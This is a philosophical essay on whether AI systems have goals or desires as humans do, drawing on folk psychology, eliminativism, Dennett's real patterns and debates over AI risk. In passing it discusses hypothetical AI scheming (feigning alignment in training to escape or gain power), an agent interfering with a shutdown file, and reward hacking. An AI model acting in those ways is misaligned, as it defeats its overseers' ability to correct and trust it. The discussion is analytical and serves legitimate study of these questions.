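# Do people have goals in a sense that AI systems lack? The charge of a double standard

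## The demand for genuine goals and the charge of inconsistency

Some people who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous say that AI systems have no goals. On this view, warnings about what such a system might pursue are as confused as warnings about what a calculator wants. A common reply is that human goals are not much easier to find. A brain contains firing neurons, and a person's behavior shows tendencies, many of them inconsistent. According to this reply, doubters who still say that people have goals are holding machines to a standard that people could not meet. The dispute draws on experiments with people and machines, and on the philosophy of mind, where arguments about the nature of desire are far older than AI.

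In January 2026 the computer scientist Jessica Hullman published a comic sketch of the dispute, *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*. A speaker has given language models a series of medical decisions and wants to infer from their reported beliefs and choices what they treat as valuable. Someone objects to the word "beliefs". The speaker answers that human beliefs are unsteady too, because what people report depends on how a researcher asks and often fails to explain what they then decide. This doesn't persuade the audience, so the speaker tries other words. The objection to "subjective distributions" is that "subjective" implies someone having an experience. The objection to "probability distribution" is that the numbers may not behave like real probabilities, though the speaker points out that people's often don't either. "Representation" might imply intent. The speaker ends up with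 "states", but someone objects to that too, and time runs out.

In the comments, Hullman wrote that such terms can be useful as long as authors say what they mean by them. She was not claiming that models have minds, and she said she doubts claims that language models have human-like feelings. Another commenter, Dale Lehman, agreed that nobody quite knows what human belief is, but denied that this ignorance removes the difference between a person and a machine. The sketch is about beliefs, but the same dispute about wanting matters more, because warnings about AI are often about what a system will try to do.

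### Desires, goals and trained networks

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, a woman crosses the road because she wants bread and believes the bakery is on the other side. A desire, or want, in this usage is a state that, together with beliefs, disposes its owner to bring something about. A goal is the outcome that a system tends to bring about even when circumstances change. A heater with a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees whether the door is open or shut, so it has a goal in this sense, though few people would say it has a desire. The dispute is partly about whether every goal involves a desire.

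The AI systems at issue are mostly language models, which are networks of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called parameters. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (2025) puts their count at hundreds of billions or trillions, all estimated from human writing. In the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the word or piece that came next. It is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if *p* was one in a hundred. An automatic procedure shifts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across an enormous body of text.

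Developers usually then use reinforcement learning. The network produces whole answers or sequences of actions, a grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely. An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and runs in a loop, so the result of one action becomes part of the input for the next.

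Developers choose the penalty and the grader's criteria, and they or their customers can write a task into the prompt. But they do not program the network's lasting tendencies directly, and have to find out afterwards what those are. The network's own statements are weak evidence of these tendencies. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* points out that models trained on human text reproduce human errors and biases. The same training would teach a model to talk about its wants whether or not it had any.

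### A thick sense of "goal" and a thin one

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2026) complains that nearly all scenarios of AI domination assume that the systems will be agents with unified drives, as people are. He blames this partly on the use of the word "goals" for two different things. In evolved creatures, he writes, goals are "bundles of non-negotiable, context-invariant drives", accompanied by a coherent sense of self and a deep impulse to stay alive. Digital systems have programmed targets that are narrow, short-sighted and dependent on context, without a self or a wish to survive. He attributes the difference to natural selection. A language model will sit idle forever if nobody prompts it. Following the engineer Eric Drexler, he adds that many AI products are loose assemblies of models that start up for one task and then vanish, so it is unclear what would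 have a lasting goal.

The demand for genuine goals turns this contrast into a condition on the whole debate. It requires someone to show that an AI system has real goals before anyone takes seriously a warning about what the system might pursue. Boudry does not go quite so far. He thinks a model that misleads people only appears to deceive them, but he grants that the appearance can be worrying enough, and he notes that a virus may not want to kill anyone and can still wreak havoc.

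Boudry's description of evolved creatures fits hunger well but describes most of what people call their goals rather badly. Finishing a crossword, seeing the Alps and getting a paper accepted are narrow, negotiable aims that people drop when circumstances change. A defender can answer that such aims serve deeper drives, for company or for status, and that a language model has no such drives beneath its tasks. That may be so, but it is a claim about how motives are organised, and it needs evidence about humans as well as machines. The word "programmed" also fits a trained network poorly. Boudry partly concedes this when he compares AI developers to dog breeders, who for millennia selected the traits they liked without knowing the underlying genetics.

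Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned for years about advanced AI, uses "want" in a much thinner, behavioural sense. For him, an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about feelings or inner states. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and found a socket, people would start to say so, whatever was going on inside it.

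Soares chooses this definition because long real-world projects bring too many surprises for anyone to plan them fully in advance. A system that completes such projects must therefore keep returning to the same target after each setback, so being good at long tasks is nearly the same as wanting in his sense. He adds that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, takes a similar position. According to *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post on the book, Soares and Yudkowsky hold that an AI has no wants of its own but that one can reason about it as though it did.

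Because the thin definition is easy to satisfy, less follows from meeting it. A chess program steers towards checkmate however its opponent plays, but it does nothing if the opponent tips over the board, because its goal applies only within the game. A language model can propose ways to reach an outcome and revise them as obstacles appear, and once somebody connects its proposals to real actions, the combined system meets Soares's definition. But a new prompt gives it a new target, and the gravest warnings concern targets that the operators cannot change so easily.

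### The parity argument

The charge of inconsistency, or parity argument, runs as follows.

1. According to the demand, warnings about what an AI system might pursue deserve a hearing only if the system has genuine goals.
2. A test for genuine goals must apply to people and AI systems alike, unless some difference between them justifies two tests.
3. Many ordinary human goals fail the strict tests, such as a unified self, drives that no change of context alters, or an identifiable part of the mechanism that is the goal.
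4. Some AI systems pass the lenient tests, such as steady pursuit of an outcome around obstacles.
5. People take warnings about one another's aims seriously without first settling whether human goals are genuine.
6. So anyone who makes the demand of AI alone is inconsistent, unless they can name a difference that justifies it.

The argument's weak spot is that there may be a test, stricter than the lenient ones and more lenient than the strict ones, that most human goals pass and present AI systems fail. Such a test might require a goal to last for months without anyone restating it. A critic who can find one and show that it was not made up for the occasion escapes the charge of inconsistency. Premise 5 also supports the argument less than it seems to. People don't question whether one another's goals are genuine because they have long experience of how humans behave, and their experience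 with AI agents is short.

"Parity" can also mean several things. The strongest claim is that some AI systems have the same kind of state that people have when they desire something, whatever that state turns out to be. This claim about the nature of desire fails if desire requires something that machines lack, such as a body with needs.

A more modest claim is that the standard of evidence should be the same. Conduct that would count as evidence of a motive in a person or an animal should also count in a machine, though the verdicts may still differ. Boudry quotes an exchange where this standard matters. Séb Krier of Google had criticised the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for assuming that AI must come as a unitary entity with its own drives. The group answered that people who build AI talk about its motivations because doing so is "useful and predictive". Boudry objects that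 the group has merely assumed there is no other way to make sense of the behaviour. His objection is fair but incomplete, because a rival description would have to predict the behaviour at least as well, and he does not supply one.

The third claim, about *the same practical treatment*, is that people should take the same precautions where the likely conduct is the same. This needs no agreement about minds. A bank guards its accounts against both thieves and self-copying malware, though only the thieves have motives. Being in the same mental state also doesn't guarantee the same treatment, since a toddler and an adult may both want the car keys but call for different responses.

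Applying the same test to people and machines means accepting either that some machines have goals, if the test is lenient, or that people may not, if it is strict. One reply to Hullman's post took the strict approach to belief, saying that chatbots have no beliefs but that arguably humans don't either.

The danger from an AI system depends on which outcomes it tends towards, how much it can do, and whether people can redirect it, so neither result shows that AI is dangerous. A system with goals in as full a sense as any person's may only aim to tidy a spreadsheet, or may lack the means to do harm. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* considers the harder case, in which training leaves AI systems with a mix of strange, inhuman drives. It argues that the worry is serious but less alarming than Yudkowsky thinks. If nobody has goals, then people have fought wars and committed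 fraud without them, and a warning about AI becomes a prediction about behaviour, as likely or unlikely as it was before.

### Inflated standards for machines

One reason people hold machines to a test that humans fail is what the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls "anthropofabulation". The term means scoring non-humans against an inflated picture of human competence. It combines a habit of defining mental terms by their human form with an exaggerated view of human thought, drawn from introspection and tradition. Comparative psychologists made this mistake when they overlooked the difference between testing children on a familiar caregiver's lap and testing chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas.

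Buckner's example closest to goals concerns reward hacking, which means collecting a reward without doing what the designer intended. OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game, and the boat went round in circles collecting points. Buckner compares this with players of the video game *Fallout 4* who built and dismantled copper statues of a baseball player for twelve hours straight because each one earned a little experience. Nobody concludes that those players lack "genuine" rationality; the remedy is to patch the game. Unlike the boat program, the players could stop and do something else, but the comparison still shows that odd conduct under a badly chosen reward does not prove that a machine's goals are fake.

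Buckner is wary of the words "real" and "genuine" because a critic can tighten the definition each time a machine meets a benchmark. Some critics have said that real learning requires the learner to formally demonstrate what it has learned, which implies that children never really learn to walk. He does not claim to have proved that networks and brains are deeply alike, and he allows that there may be good reasons to ask more of machines than of people. His cases are about learning and perception, so applying the diagnosis to goals extends it.

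Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two more specific mistakes. Auxiliary oversight means overlooking the possibility that something other than a missing ability caused a poor result. In one study, humans did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, but Andrew Lampinen noticed that the humans had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better. Mechanistic chauvinism means assuming that an ability cannot be genuine if the machine's method differs from the human one. For example, a network that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person adds that way.

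An agent that abandons a long project may have lost its notes rather than its goal, and ignoring that possibility would be auxiliary oversight. But Millière and Rathkopf require an excusing factor to be conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Memory is separate from grammar, but less clearly separate from having a goal, because keeping an aim over time is arguably part of having it.

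### When a difference justifies different treatment

Millière and Rathkopf call reasoning biased when it lacks adequate justification, and they warn equally against attributing human qualities to models on weak evidence. Treating people and machines differently is therefore not a mistake in itself, but the difference cited has to be real and relevant to the claim at issue.

According to an essay in Scientific American, language models differ from people in that they cannot form beliefs, revise them or check them against the world. The essay grants that people are often wrong too, so pointing to human error does not rebut it. If the claim were true, it would matter a good deal, since desires guide action only together with beliefs. But it is a factual claim, and experiments on how models respond to new evidence are more relevant to it than any general account of what models are.

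The second condition is easier to overlook. Boudry's contrast includes several differences, which bear on different claims. A model's lack of hunger or any stake in survival bears on whether it has interests that could be harmed. It bears much less on whether an agent will delete a company's backups while finishing a task. The relevant difference there is dependence on context. If a new instruction reliably replaces an agent's target, the operators can stop it by typing one, and there is much less reason to fear a long, concealed campaign. The operators have a problem if the old target sometimes persists, even if the agent has no self.

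## Arguments that nobody has desires

Eliminativism is the view that the beliefs and desires of folk psychology do not exist. If it is true, critics of AI risk who demand genuine goals of machines are asking for something that people lack too. According to the philosopher William Lycan, nobody accepts eliminativism without qualification, and its best-known defenders have treated it as a plausible conjecture or a good bet. Their arguments are still useful here because an eliminativist has to spell out what would be happening inside a person who had a desire.

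### A theory that might be false

Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, starts from the claim that folk psychology is a theory, although people absorb it without noticing. Anyone who explains or predicts a person's behaviour relies on rough laws that connect circumstances, inner states and actions. Churchland writes several of these laws in logical notation. The one about desire comes to this:

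> If *x* desires that *p*, believes that *p* will hold if *q* does, and can bring about *q*, then *x* brings about *q*, unless *x* has conflicting desires or prefers another way.

For the woman who wants bread, *p* is that she has bread and *q* is that she crosses the road to the bakery. Churchland compares the psychological law with the physical law that a body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. The variables in the physical law stand for numbers, while those in the psychological law stand for propositions, which are what sentences express. This is why philosophers call beliefs and desires "propositional attitudes".

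If folk psychology is a theory, then the claim that another person has desires is a hypothesis, justified to the extent that it explains her behaviour better than rival hypotheses do. Churchland extends this to one's own case, because he regards introspection as a learned habit of describing inner states in the theory's terms. A person's certainty that she has desires could therefore be as wrong as the ancient certainty that a sphere of stars turns every day. If he is right, humans cannot be exempted from the demand for genuine goals on the grounds that they know by introspection what they want. Readers who find their own thirst more certain than any theory will resist this step. Churchland supports it mainly by pointing to the number of philosophical problems it would solve.

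Churchland then argues that folk psychology is a poor theory. It explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, memory or the ability to catch a ball on the run. If learning consists of storing and handling propositional attitudes, the theory cannot explain how an infant first learns to do that. People also apply it to fewer things than they once did, when they explained the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy. Churchland thinks that even human behaviour is something we explain hardly better with it than Sophocles did. His most serious complaint is that folk psychology does not connect with the sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together in a single account of human beings, and he sees no sign that desires will become part of it. He suggests that alchemy must have looked similarly isolated as chemistry developed.

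Churchland concludes only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination, and says that the facts do not yet support a stronger claim.

Much of Churchland's list of failures concerns things that people do not use folk psychology to explain. Nobody appeals to beliefs and desires to explain depth perception, for example. Where people do use the theory, it works well. Two strangers can agree by phone to meet at a station next Tuesday, and each can predict where the other will be without knowing anything about neurons. Terence Horgan and James Woodward defended folk psychology in 1985 partly by pointing to such successes. Churchland grants that the theory predicts a good deal, but he doubts that this shows its categories are sound. Alchemists could also control some of their materials, and he credits this mostly to the craft they learned as apprentices.

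Folk psychology's poor fit with neuroscience is also less damaging than it looks. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* points out that classical genetics has not been reduced to molecular genetics, and that this is no reason to discard classical genetics. Folk psychology could likewise remain useful and true without matching anything in neuroscience.

Functionalists have another reply to Churchland, which matters especially for machines. They hold that a state is a desire because of its causal relations to perception, behaviour and other states, whatever it is made of. On this view a computer could have desires, and no discovery about neurons could show that people lack them. Churchland answers that an alchemist could have defended alchemy in the same way, by saying that being "ensouled by mercury" is a functional state, consisting in a tendency to shine, to melt when heated and so on, and that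 chemistry therefore cannot refute it. The parody shows that a functional definition cannot save a bad theory, but whether folk psychology is a bad theory depends on whether a mature neuroscience would sort inner states in a completely different way.

Some philosophers have thought that eliminativism refutes itself. To assert it, they say, is to express a belief and to intend to communicate, so if it were true, the assertion would be only noise. Churchland knew of this objection in 1981, and Lynne Rudder Baker later developed it at length. Churchland replies that the objection assumes a theory of meaning that depends on folk psychology, which is what he is questioning. He borrows a comparison from Patricia Churchland. A seventeenth-century believer in vital spirit might have argued that anyone who denies vital spirit must lack it, and so must be dead and unable to deny anything. This is a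 fair answer to the charge of contradiction, but eliminativists still need to explain what people do when they assert something, if they are not expressing beliefs.

### A network without separate beliefs

Churchland's case rests largely on folk psychology's record. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, look instead at how a brain might store information. They argue that if a certain kind of neural network is the right model of human memory, then beliefs and desires do not exist. They do not argue that the model is right.

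Ramsey, Stich and Garon first describe what folk psychology requires of a belief or desire. It must be functionally discrete, so that a person can gain or lose it while the rest stay as they were. It must also have a meaning and be able to cause behaviour. They call these three properties together "propositional modularity". In one of their examples, Alice wants to send some e-mail and also wants to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do both at her office. Folk psychology allows that she went there only because she wanted to talk to her assistant, even though her desire to send e-mail would have been enough by itself. So each desire has to be a separate state that can either contribute to a particular action or play no part in it.

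They then built a small network, Network A, in which nothing meets this description. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each sentence as a string of 16 ones and zeros. "Dogs have fur", for example, was 11000011 00001111, where the first eight digits stood for dogs and the last eight for having fur. The training set contained ten true sentences and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". An automatic procedure adjusted the strengths of the connections until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified some sentences outside the training set correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

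Network A stores the information that dogs have fur, but not in any one place. Many connections and hidden units contribute to each answer, and each connection contributes to many answers. The authors conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the information that dogs have fur helped produce a particular answer. They also trained a Network B on the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Network B differed from Network A in many places, and no part of the difference could be identified as the information that fish have eggs. A more traditional model of memory would have stored the new sentence as one identifiable item.

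Ramsey and colleagues deny that a belief could be the pattern of activity in the hidden units. When "Dogs have fur" entered Network A, the four units took the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each sentence had its own pattern. But such a pattern lasts only while the sentence is at the input, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials and seldom think about it. The network's tendency to produce the pattern does last, but all its tendencies depend on the same connections, so one cannot be active while another is idle. Ramsey and colleagues concede that there might be a discrete code that nobody has noticed, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. Researchers can now look for such codes in much larger networks by altering their internal activity.

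The network is limited as evidence about desire, because it only sorts sentences into true and false. The paper claims that its argument extends straightforwardly to desires, and Alice's case does show that folk psychology requires the same of desires as of beliefs. But a brain might spread its knowledge of animals across millions of connections and still have a dedicated circuit for thirst.

The philosopher Andy Clark defended the idea of separate beliefs and desires by proposing that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. This test does not require each belief to have its own part of the network. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, objects that the test fails when a person has a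 spare reason. If Alice had not wanted to see her assistant, she might have gone to the office anyway for the e-mail. The test would then imply that her wish to see him did not help cause her to go, although it did.

Other philosophers deny that folk psychology requires anything so specific of the brain. Bogdan (2015) argues that it is a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, and that using it does not commit people to a particular mental architecture. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* compares the case with physics. Quantum theory does not vindicate the everyday view of tables and chairs, but nobody concludes that tables and chairs don't exist. These replies seem right about most everyday uses of "want". They fit less well with cases such as a quarrel over whether somebody married for love or money, where people assume there is a fact about which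 motive led to the marriage.

A critic of AI risk arguments who demands to be shown an identifiable component that *is* the AI's goal is asking for the discreteness that Ramsey and colleagues describe. Whether people meet that standard depends on how the brain stores motives, so the critic cannot be sure that they do.

### From a false theory to missing desires

Even if folk psychology is seriously wrong about desires, it doesn't follow that there are none. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but the planets exist. By contrast, phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, turned out not to exist. In 1990 Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they had no general rule for telling the two kinds of case apart, and that the verdict would be a judgement call.

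Stich soon came to think that this gap was fatal. To close it, an eliminativist needs a theory of reference, an account of what makes a word refer to something in the world. On one such theory, a word refers to whatever fits most of the descriptions people associate with it. In its crudest form, this theory implies that desires do not exist if people are wrong about them in a few ways, and the same reasoning would rule out nearly everything in science. Lycan prefers a theory on which "belief" refers to some natural kind, whatever that turns out to be, just as "water" referred to water before anyone knew its chemistry. On that theory, people could be wrong about almost everything to do with beliefs and still have them. But then it is hard to see why phlogiston does not exist too, as a badly misdescribed form of oxygen.

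Stich had once expected the right theory of reference to lie somewhere between these. He now concluded that no theory of reference is correct for cases like this, so the statement "there are no desires" is probably neither true nor false. He was writing about people, but the same difficulty could arise with machines. If researchers found states in a language model that resemble human desires in some ways but not others, there might be no fact about whether the word "desire" covers them. The question of whether the model has genuine goals would then have no correct answer, however much anyone learned about the model.

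### Motives made up on the spot

Nick Chater, a professor of behavioural science, says in *The Mind Is Flat* that nobody in history has ever been guided by inner beliefs or desires, any more than by evil spirits. He thinks it is an illusion that our actions come from a deep store of motives. In his view, the brain makes up an action, and then a motive to explain it, as the moment requires.

Chater illustrates this with Anna Karenina. Readers can say at once whether she expected to die under the train, or whether she thought her son would be better off without her. They cannot be reporting her hidden thoughts, because she is fictional and has none. If Anna were real and had survived, she could answer the same questions just as quickly, and Chater suggests that she would be inventing her answers too. The example shows that people can produce convincing motives without consulting any, but not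 that they always do. Chater's case therefore depends on experiments, including work on how unstable people's preferences are.

Chater's own account leaves room for something like lasting desires. In his view, the brain improvises each new thought but tries to keep it consistent with memory traces of earlier ones, much as a judge decides each case by reinterpreting past cases. A legal system that works by precedent can treat theft in much the same way for centuries, even though nobody has written the rule down in one place. Similarly, a person whose memory traces reliably lead her back to the piano every evening arguably wants to play it. Bekinschtein (2018), in a review of *The Mind Is Flat*, likes the idea of constant improvisation but is reluctant to accept that people have no desires, motives or fears.

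Chater's picture of the mind resembles an ordinary description of a language model, which continues a text so that each new piece fits what came before. If he is right about people, a critic cannot dismiss a model's apparent motives merely because it produces them as it goes along. Still, a person draws on traces built up over a lifetime, while a model without stored notes begins each conversation with only its trained parameters and the new prompt.

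### Warnings without desires

Eliminativism supports the parity argument less than it might seem to, because even if people have no desires, it doesn't follow that AI systems have them. A critic can consistently say that neither people nor machines want anything.

If nobody has desires, warnings about AI would have to be reworded as predictions about behaviour. "The agent wants to avoid being shut down" might become "when its input indicates a coming shutdown, the agent tends to act in ways that prevent it, and tries another way if the first one fails". This describes a goal in the thin, behavioural sense, which eliminativism does not deny.

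But Churchland's law about desire lets an observer predict actions that nobody has seen before, which a list of past behaviour does not. If an agent wants to stay running and learns that a certain file controls the shutdown, the law predicts that it will interfere with the file, even if it has never touched one like it. To be as useful as the original, the reworded warning has to include a generalisation that covers new methods as well as old ones. If the evidence supports that generalisation for a given system, a sceptic could fairly ask how the reworded claim differs from saying that the agent has a desire.

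Churchland hoped that neuroscience would provide better generalisations. He imagined a theory that describes brain states as solid shapes in a space of four or five dimensions, with spoken sentences as their flat shadows. A comparable theory of trained networks would let engineers predict dangerous behaviour without saying that a network wants anything. Until they have one, engineers have the same practical reason to use everyday words like "want" for networks as people have always had to use them for one another.

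### Doubts about goals as a reason for calm

Scepticism about goals can also support the view that the danger from AI is overstated. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, use it against one argument for expecting AI systems to scheme, that is, to pretend to share their developers' aims while planning to escape or gain power. In that argument, which comes from a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, a system with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to behave well during training, so that it could pursue the goal later. A system that behaves well without such a plan needs a much more specific goal. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, and, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

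Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks never learn anything general. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of 100 million possible addition problems. Of all the functions that get those 992 right, the share that would get even half of the others right is too small for standard software to compute. The network still learned to add numbers it had not seen. Counting possibilities is misleading because training does not choose among them evenly.

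A defender of the counting argument might answer that goals are a special case because an AI may have a "goal slot", a component whose contents could change while the rest of the system planned just as well for the new goal. The goal would then explain the AI's behaviour, and it might make sense to spread probability evenly over the possible goals. Belrose and Pope call this view "goal realism" and reject it in favour of "goal reductionism". They think an AI learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and that a goal is only a label people may find convenient for the resulting behaviour. They cite Daniel Dennett and the Churchlands as philosophers with similar views, although the Churchlands go further and deny that mental states are about anything.

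They add that even an explicit objective inside a system may be a poor guide to what the system does. They imagine hospital software that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. If it generated vastly more plans, they argue, it would find odd ones that fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It would not start blackmailing the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits.

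In a later comment, Belrose called the attack on goal realism "an argument in the alternative", meaning that readers who already reject counting all possibilities equally don't need it. One commenter on the post objected that a better count would give simpler possibilities more weight. Such a count predicts that networks will generalise, but the commenter thought it still predicts unwanted goals, because a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was.

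Goal reductionism is less reassuring if it also applies to people. If human goals are also only labels for patterns of behaviour, then embezzlers and spies scheme without goal slots. People sometimes plot, even though, as Belrose and Pope remark, the language area of a person's brain does not secretly plot while pretending to process language. Their optimism therefore has to rest mainly on their claims about training, especially that an AI will behave much like the examples it learned from. They acknowledge that these examples may contain conflicting patterns of goal-directed behaviour, and that nobody knows which will prevail in unfamiliar situations. In 2024 they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less, but someone could accept their whole account of goals and still think that figure far too low.

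## Desires as patterns in behaviour

Belrose and Pope think a goal is only a convenient label for a pattern of behaviour. Many philosophers agree about the behaviour but think a desire is a real pattern in what someone does or would do. If they are right, we don't need to find a desire in a person's brain to show that the person has it, and we don't need to find one inside a machine to show that the machine has it.

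### Desire as a disposition

A disposition is a tendency to do something when circumstances call for it, as glass tends to break when someone drops it. Dispositionalism is the view that to desire something is to be disposed to act, and on some versions to feel and think, in certain ways. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote a version from 1984 by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defined desire and belief together. In simplified form:

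> Someone desires that *P* if she tends to do what would bring *P* about, supposing her beliefs are true.
>
> Someone believes that *P* if she tends to do what would satisfy her desires, supposing that *P* and her other beliefs are true.

Desires and beliefs explain actions only in combination. A woman who crosses the road may want bread and believe that the bakery is there, or she may want to avoid the baker and believe that he is on the side she is leaving. Her later actions will rule out most such pairs, but a single action shows little about what a person or a machine wants.

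Stalnaker's definition covers only action. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also includes feelings and thoughts, in an account he developed mainly for belief. Applied to desire, it implies that someone who wants bread will also tend to enjoy its smell, feel let down when the shop has sold out, and notice bakeries. Few people fit such a profile completely. Someone who fits half of it is an in-between case, for whom neither "she wants it" nor "she doesn't" is quite right.

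A language model may fit much of what Schwitzgebel's account says about action, but nobody knows whether it feels anything. Critics of AI risk can therefore use the account as a test that most people pass and current models may fail.

Interpretationism, a close relative of dispositionalism, holds that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that are well explained by ascribing them. Its best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Davidson imagined an interpreter who starts out knowing neither a stranger's language nor her opinions, and works out both from her behaviour by assuming that she is mostly rational and mostly right.

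Dennett called his method of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) contrasts it with two other ways of predicting what a system will do. An observer who takes the physical stance applies the laws of physics, and one who takes the design stance assumes the system will work as its designer, or evolution, shaped it to. An observer who takes the intentional stance ascribes to the system the beliefs it ought to have, given what it can perceive, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs. She then predicts that it will act rationally on them. For example, she would predict that a thirsty animal that can see a pool will walk towards it, unless it also sees a predator there. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably, across many situations, really has beliefs and desires.

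### Dennett's dots

Dennett held that desires are real in a sense, though some readers took him to be saying that they are useful fictions. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explained that sense with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program drew five black squares with white gaps between them, a pattern he called "bar code", and added random noise. According to Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, the noise ranged from 1% to 50% across the pictures. The squares are obvious at 1% and still visible at 25%, but at 50% nobody can see them.

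Suppose someone has to send one of these frames to a friend. Listing every dot as black or white takes 900 bits. It may be cheaper to send the rule "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions. If a proportion *p* of the dots are wrong, information theory puts the average cost of the most efficient list of exceptions at about

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] bits.

This comes to roughly 73 bits at 1% noise, 730 at 25% and the full 900 at 50%, plus a little for the rule itself. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list of dots, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Bar code is therefore real in the frames with 1% and 25% noise but not in the frame with 50%, although the same program made all of them.

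In the analogy, a frame is a person's behaviour and the bar code is a description of it in terms of beliefs and desires. Anyone who assumes that a man sees a brick flying at his head and does not want it to hit him can predict that he will duck. Nobody could make the same prediction by tracing light from the brick to his eye and signals from there to his muscles. Brons points out that the analogy works only if the noise was there from the start, like hiss in a sound recording. People's behaviour is somewhat untidy to begin with, and a desire is what an observer sees in that behaviour, rather than something pure that accidents later corrupt.

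None of this requires a part of the brain that matches the desire. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs and desires are real only if the brain contains sentence-like structures corresponding to them, much as Dennett's program contained a rule for drawing squares. Dennett answered with a second set of frames, for which the program scattered black dots thickly around five centres and thinly between them, producing five smudges. It then repeatedly picked a column of three dots at random and gave all three their majority colour. The smudges gradually gained edges and came to look much like bar code, although the program had no rule about where a square should begin.

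Many small processes in a brain could likewise add up to behaviour that the word "want" describes well. So people could still have desires even if Ramsey, Stich and Garon are right that memory has no separate parts for separate beliefs.

Dennett accepted that, on his view, two observers, Jones and Brown, might ascribe different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella and predict her behaviour equally well over the years, because each treats as noise some of what the other explains. Brown might predict that she will kill herself while Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can count his mistake among the errors he always expected to make, as Brown does when he is wrong about what she will order for dinner. Dennett thought there might be no further fact about which of them had described her real desires. Two engineers could disagree about a model in the same way, one saying that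 it wants to help people and the other that it wants their approval. Their predictions might differ only when the model can win approval by doing harm.

### One test with different results

Dennett's criterion settles only whether something has real desires, and a person and a model both do if talk of desires shortens the description of each one's behaviour. But the amount of shortening can vary, as it does with the rule for bar code, which saves around 90% of the bits in the cleanest frame and less than 20% at 25% noise. Ascriptions of desire can also differ in how much they explain and in how wide a range of circumstances they cover. A friend's love of music helps to predict her weekends, her spending and probably her life in ten years' time. A coding agent's apparent desire to make a program pass its tests may predict nearly everything it does this afternoon but nothing it does after the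 next prompt. Some researchers have tried to measure such differences.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, suggest that a good explanation makes accurate predictions that are easy to work out, and does so in many circumstances that one can specify independently. The idea that an apple falls because it wants to is easy to use, but we can only find out when an apple will want to fall by waiting to see. A man's desire for coffee is a better explanation, since it predicts that he will stop after several cups and probably want more tomorrow. It does not predict his shivering or his slips of the tongue, but Lederman and Mahowald think people still have desires because desires predict enough of their other behaviour.

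They make a similar allowance for language models. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may add that Lu teaches students and reads French. The model's training and parameters explain these answers in principle, but the answers are far easier to predict by supposing that the model believes what it has been told about Lu. This method can work even when the model makes a mistake. If it invents the claim that Lu works at Harvard, an observer can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. On this view, a model would have no beliefs if its answers about everything were wildly inconsistent.

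Lederman and Mahowald also have an argument about intentions, which are closer to desires than beliefs are. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person, and relate some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", whose life matches Robespierre's. On a standard theory, a speaker who introduces a name must intend it to refer to someone. So either the model had such an intention, or names can enter a language without one. The second possibility is not absurd, and they do not claim to have ruled out every theory on which readers supply the meaning. They conclude that interpretationists have evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Most of that evidence concerns beliefs, though, and a system could have many beliefs and want very little. They also remark that fish have desires on many philosophical views, yet few people fear that fish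 will become superintelligent.

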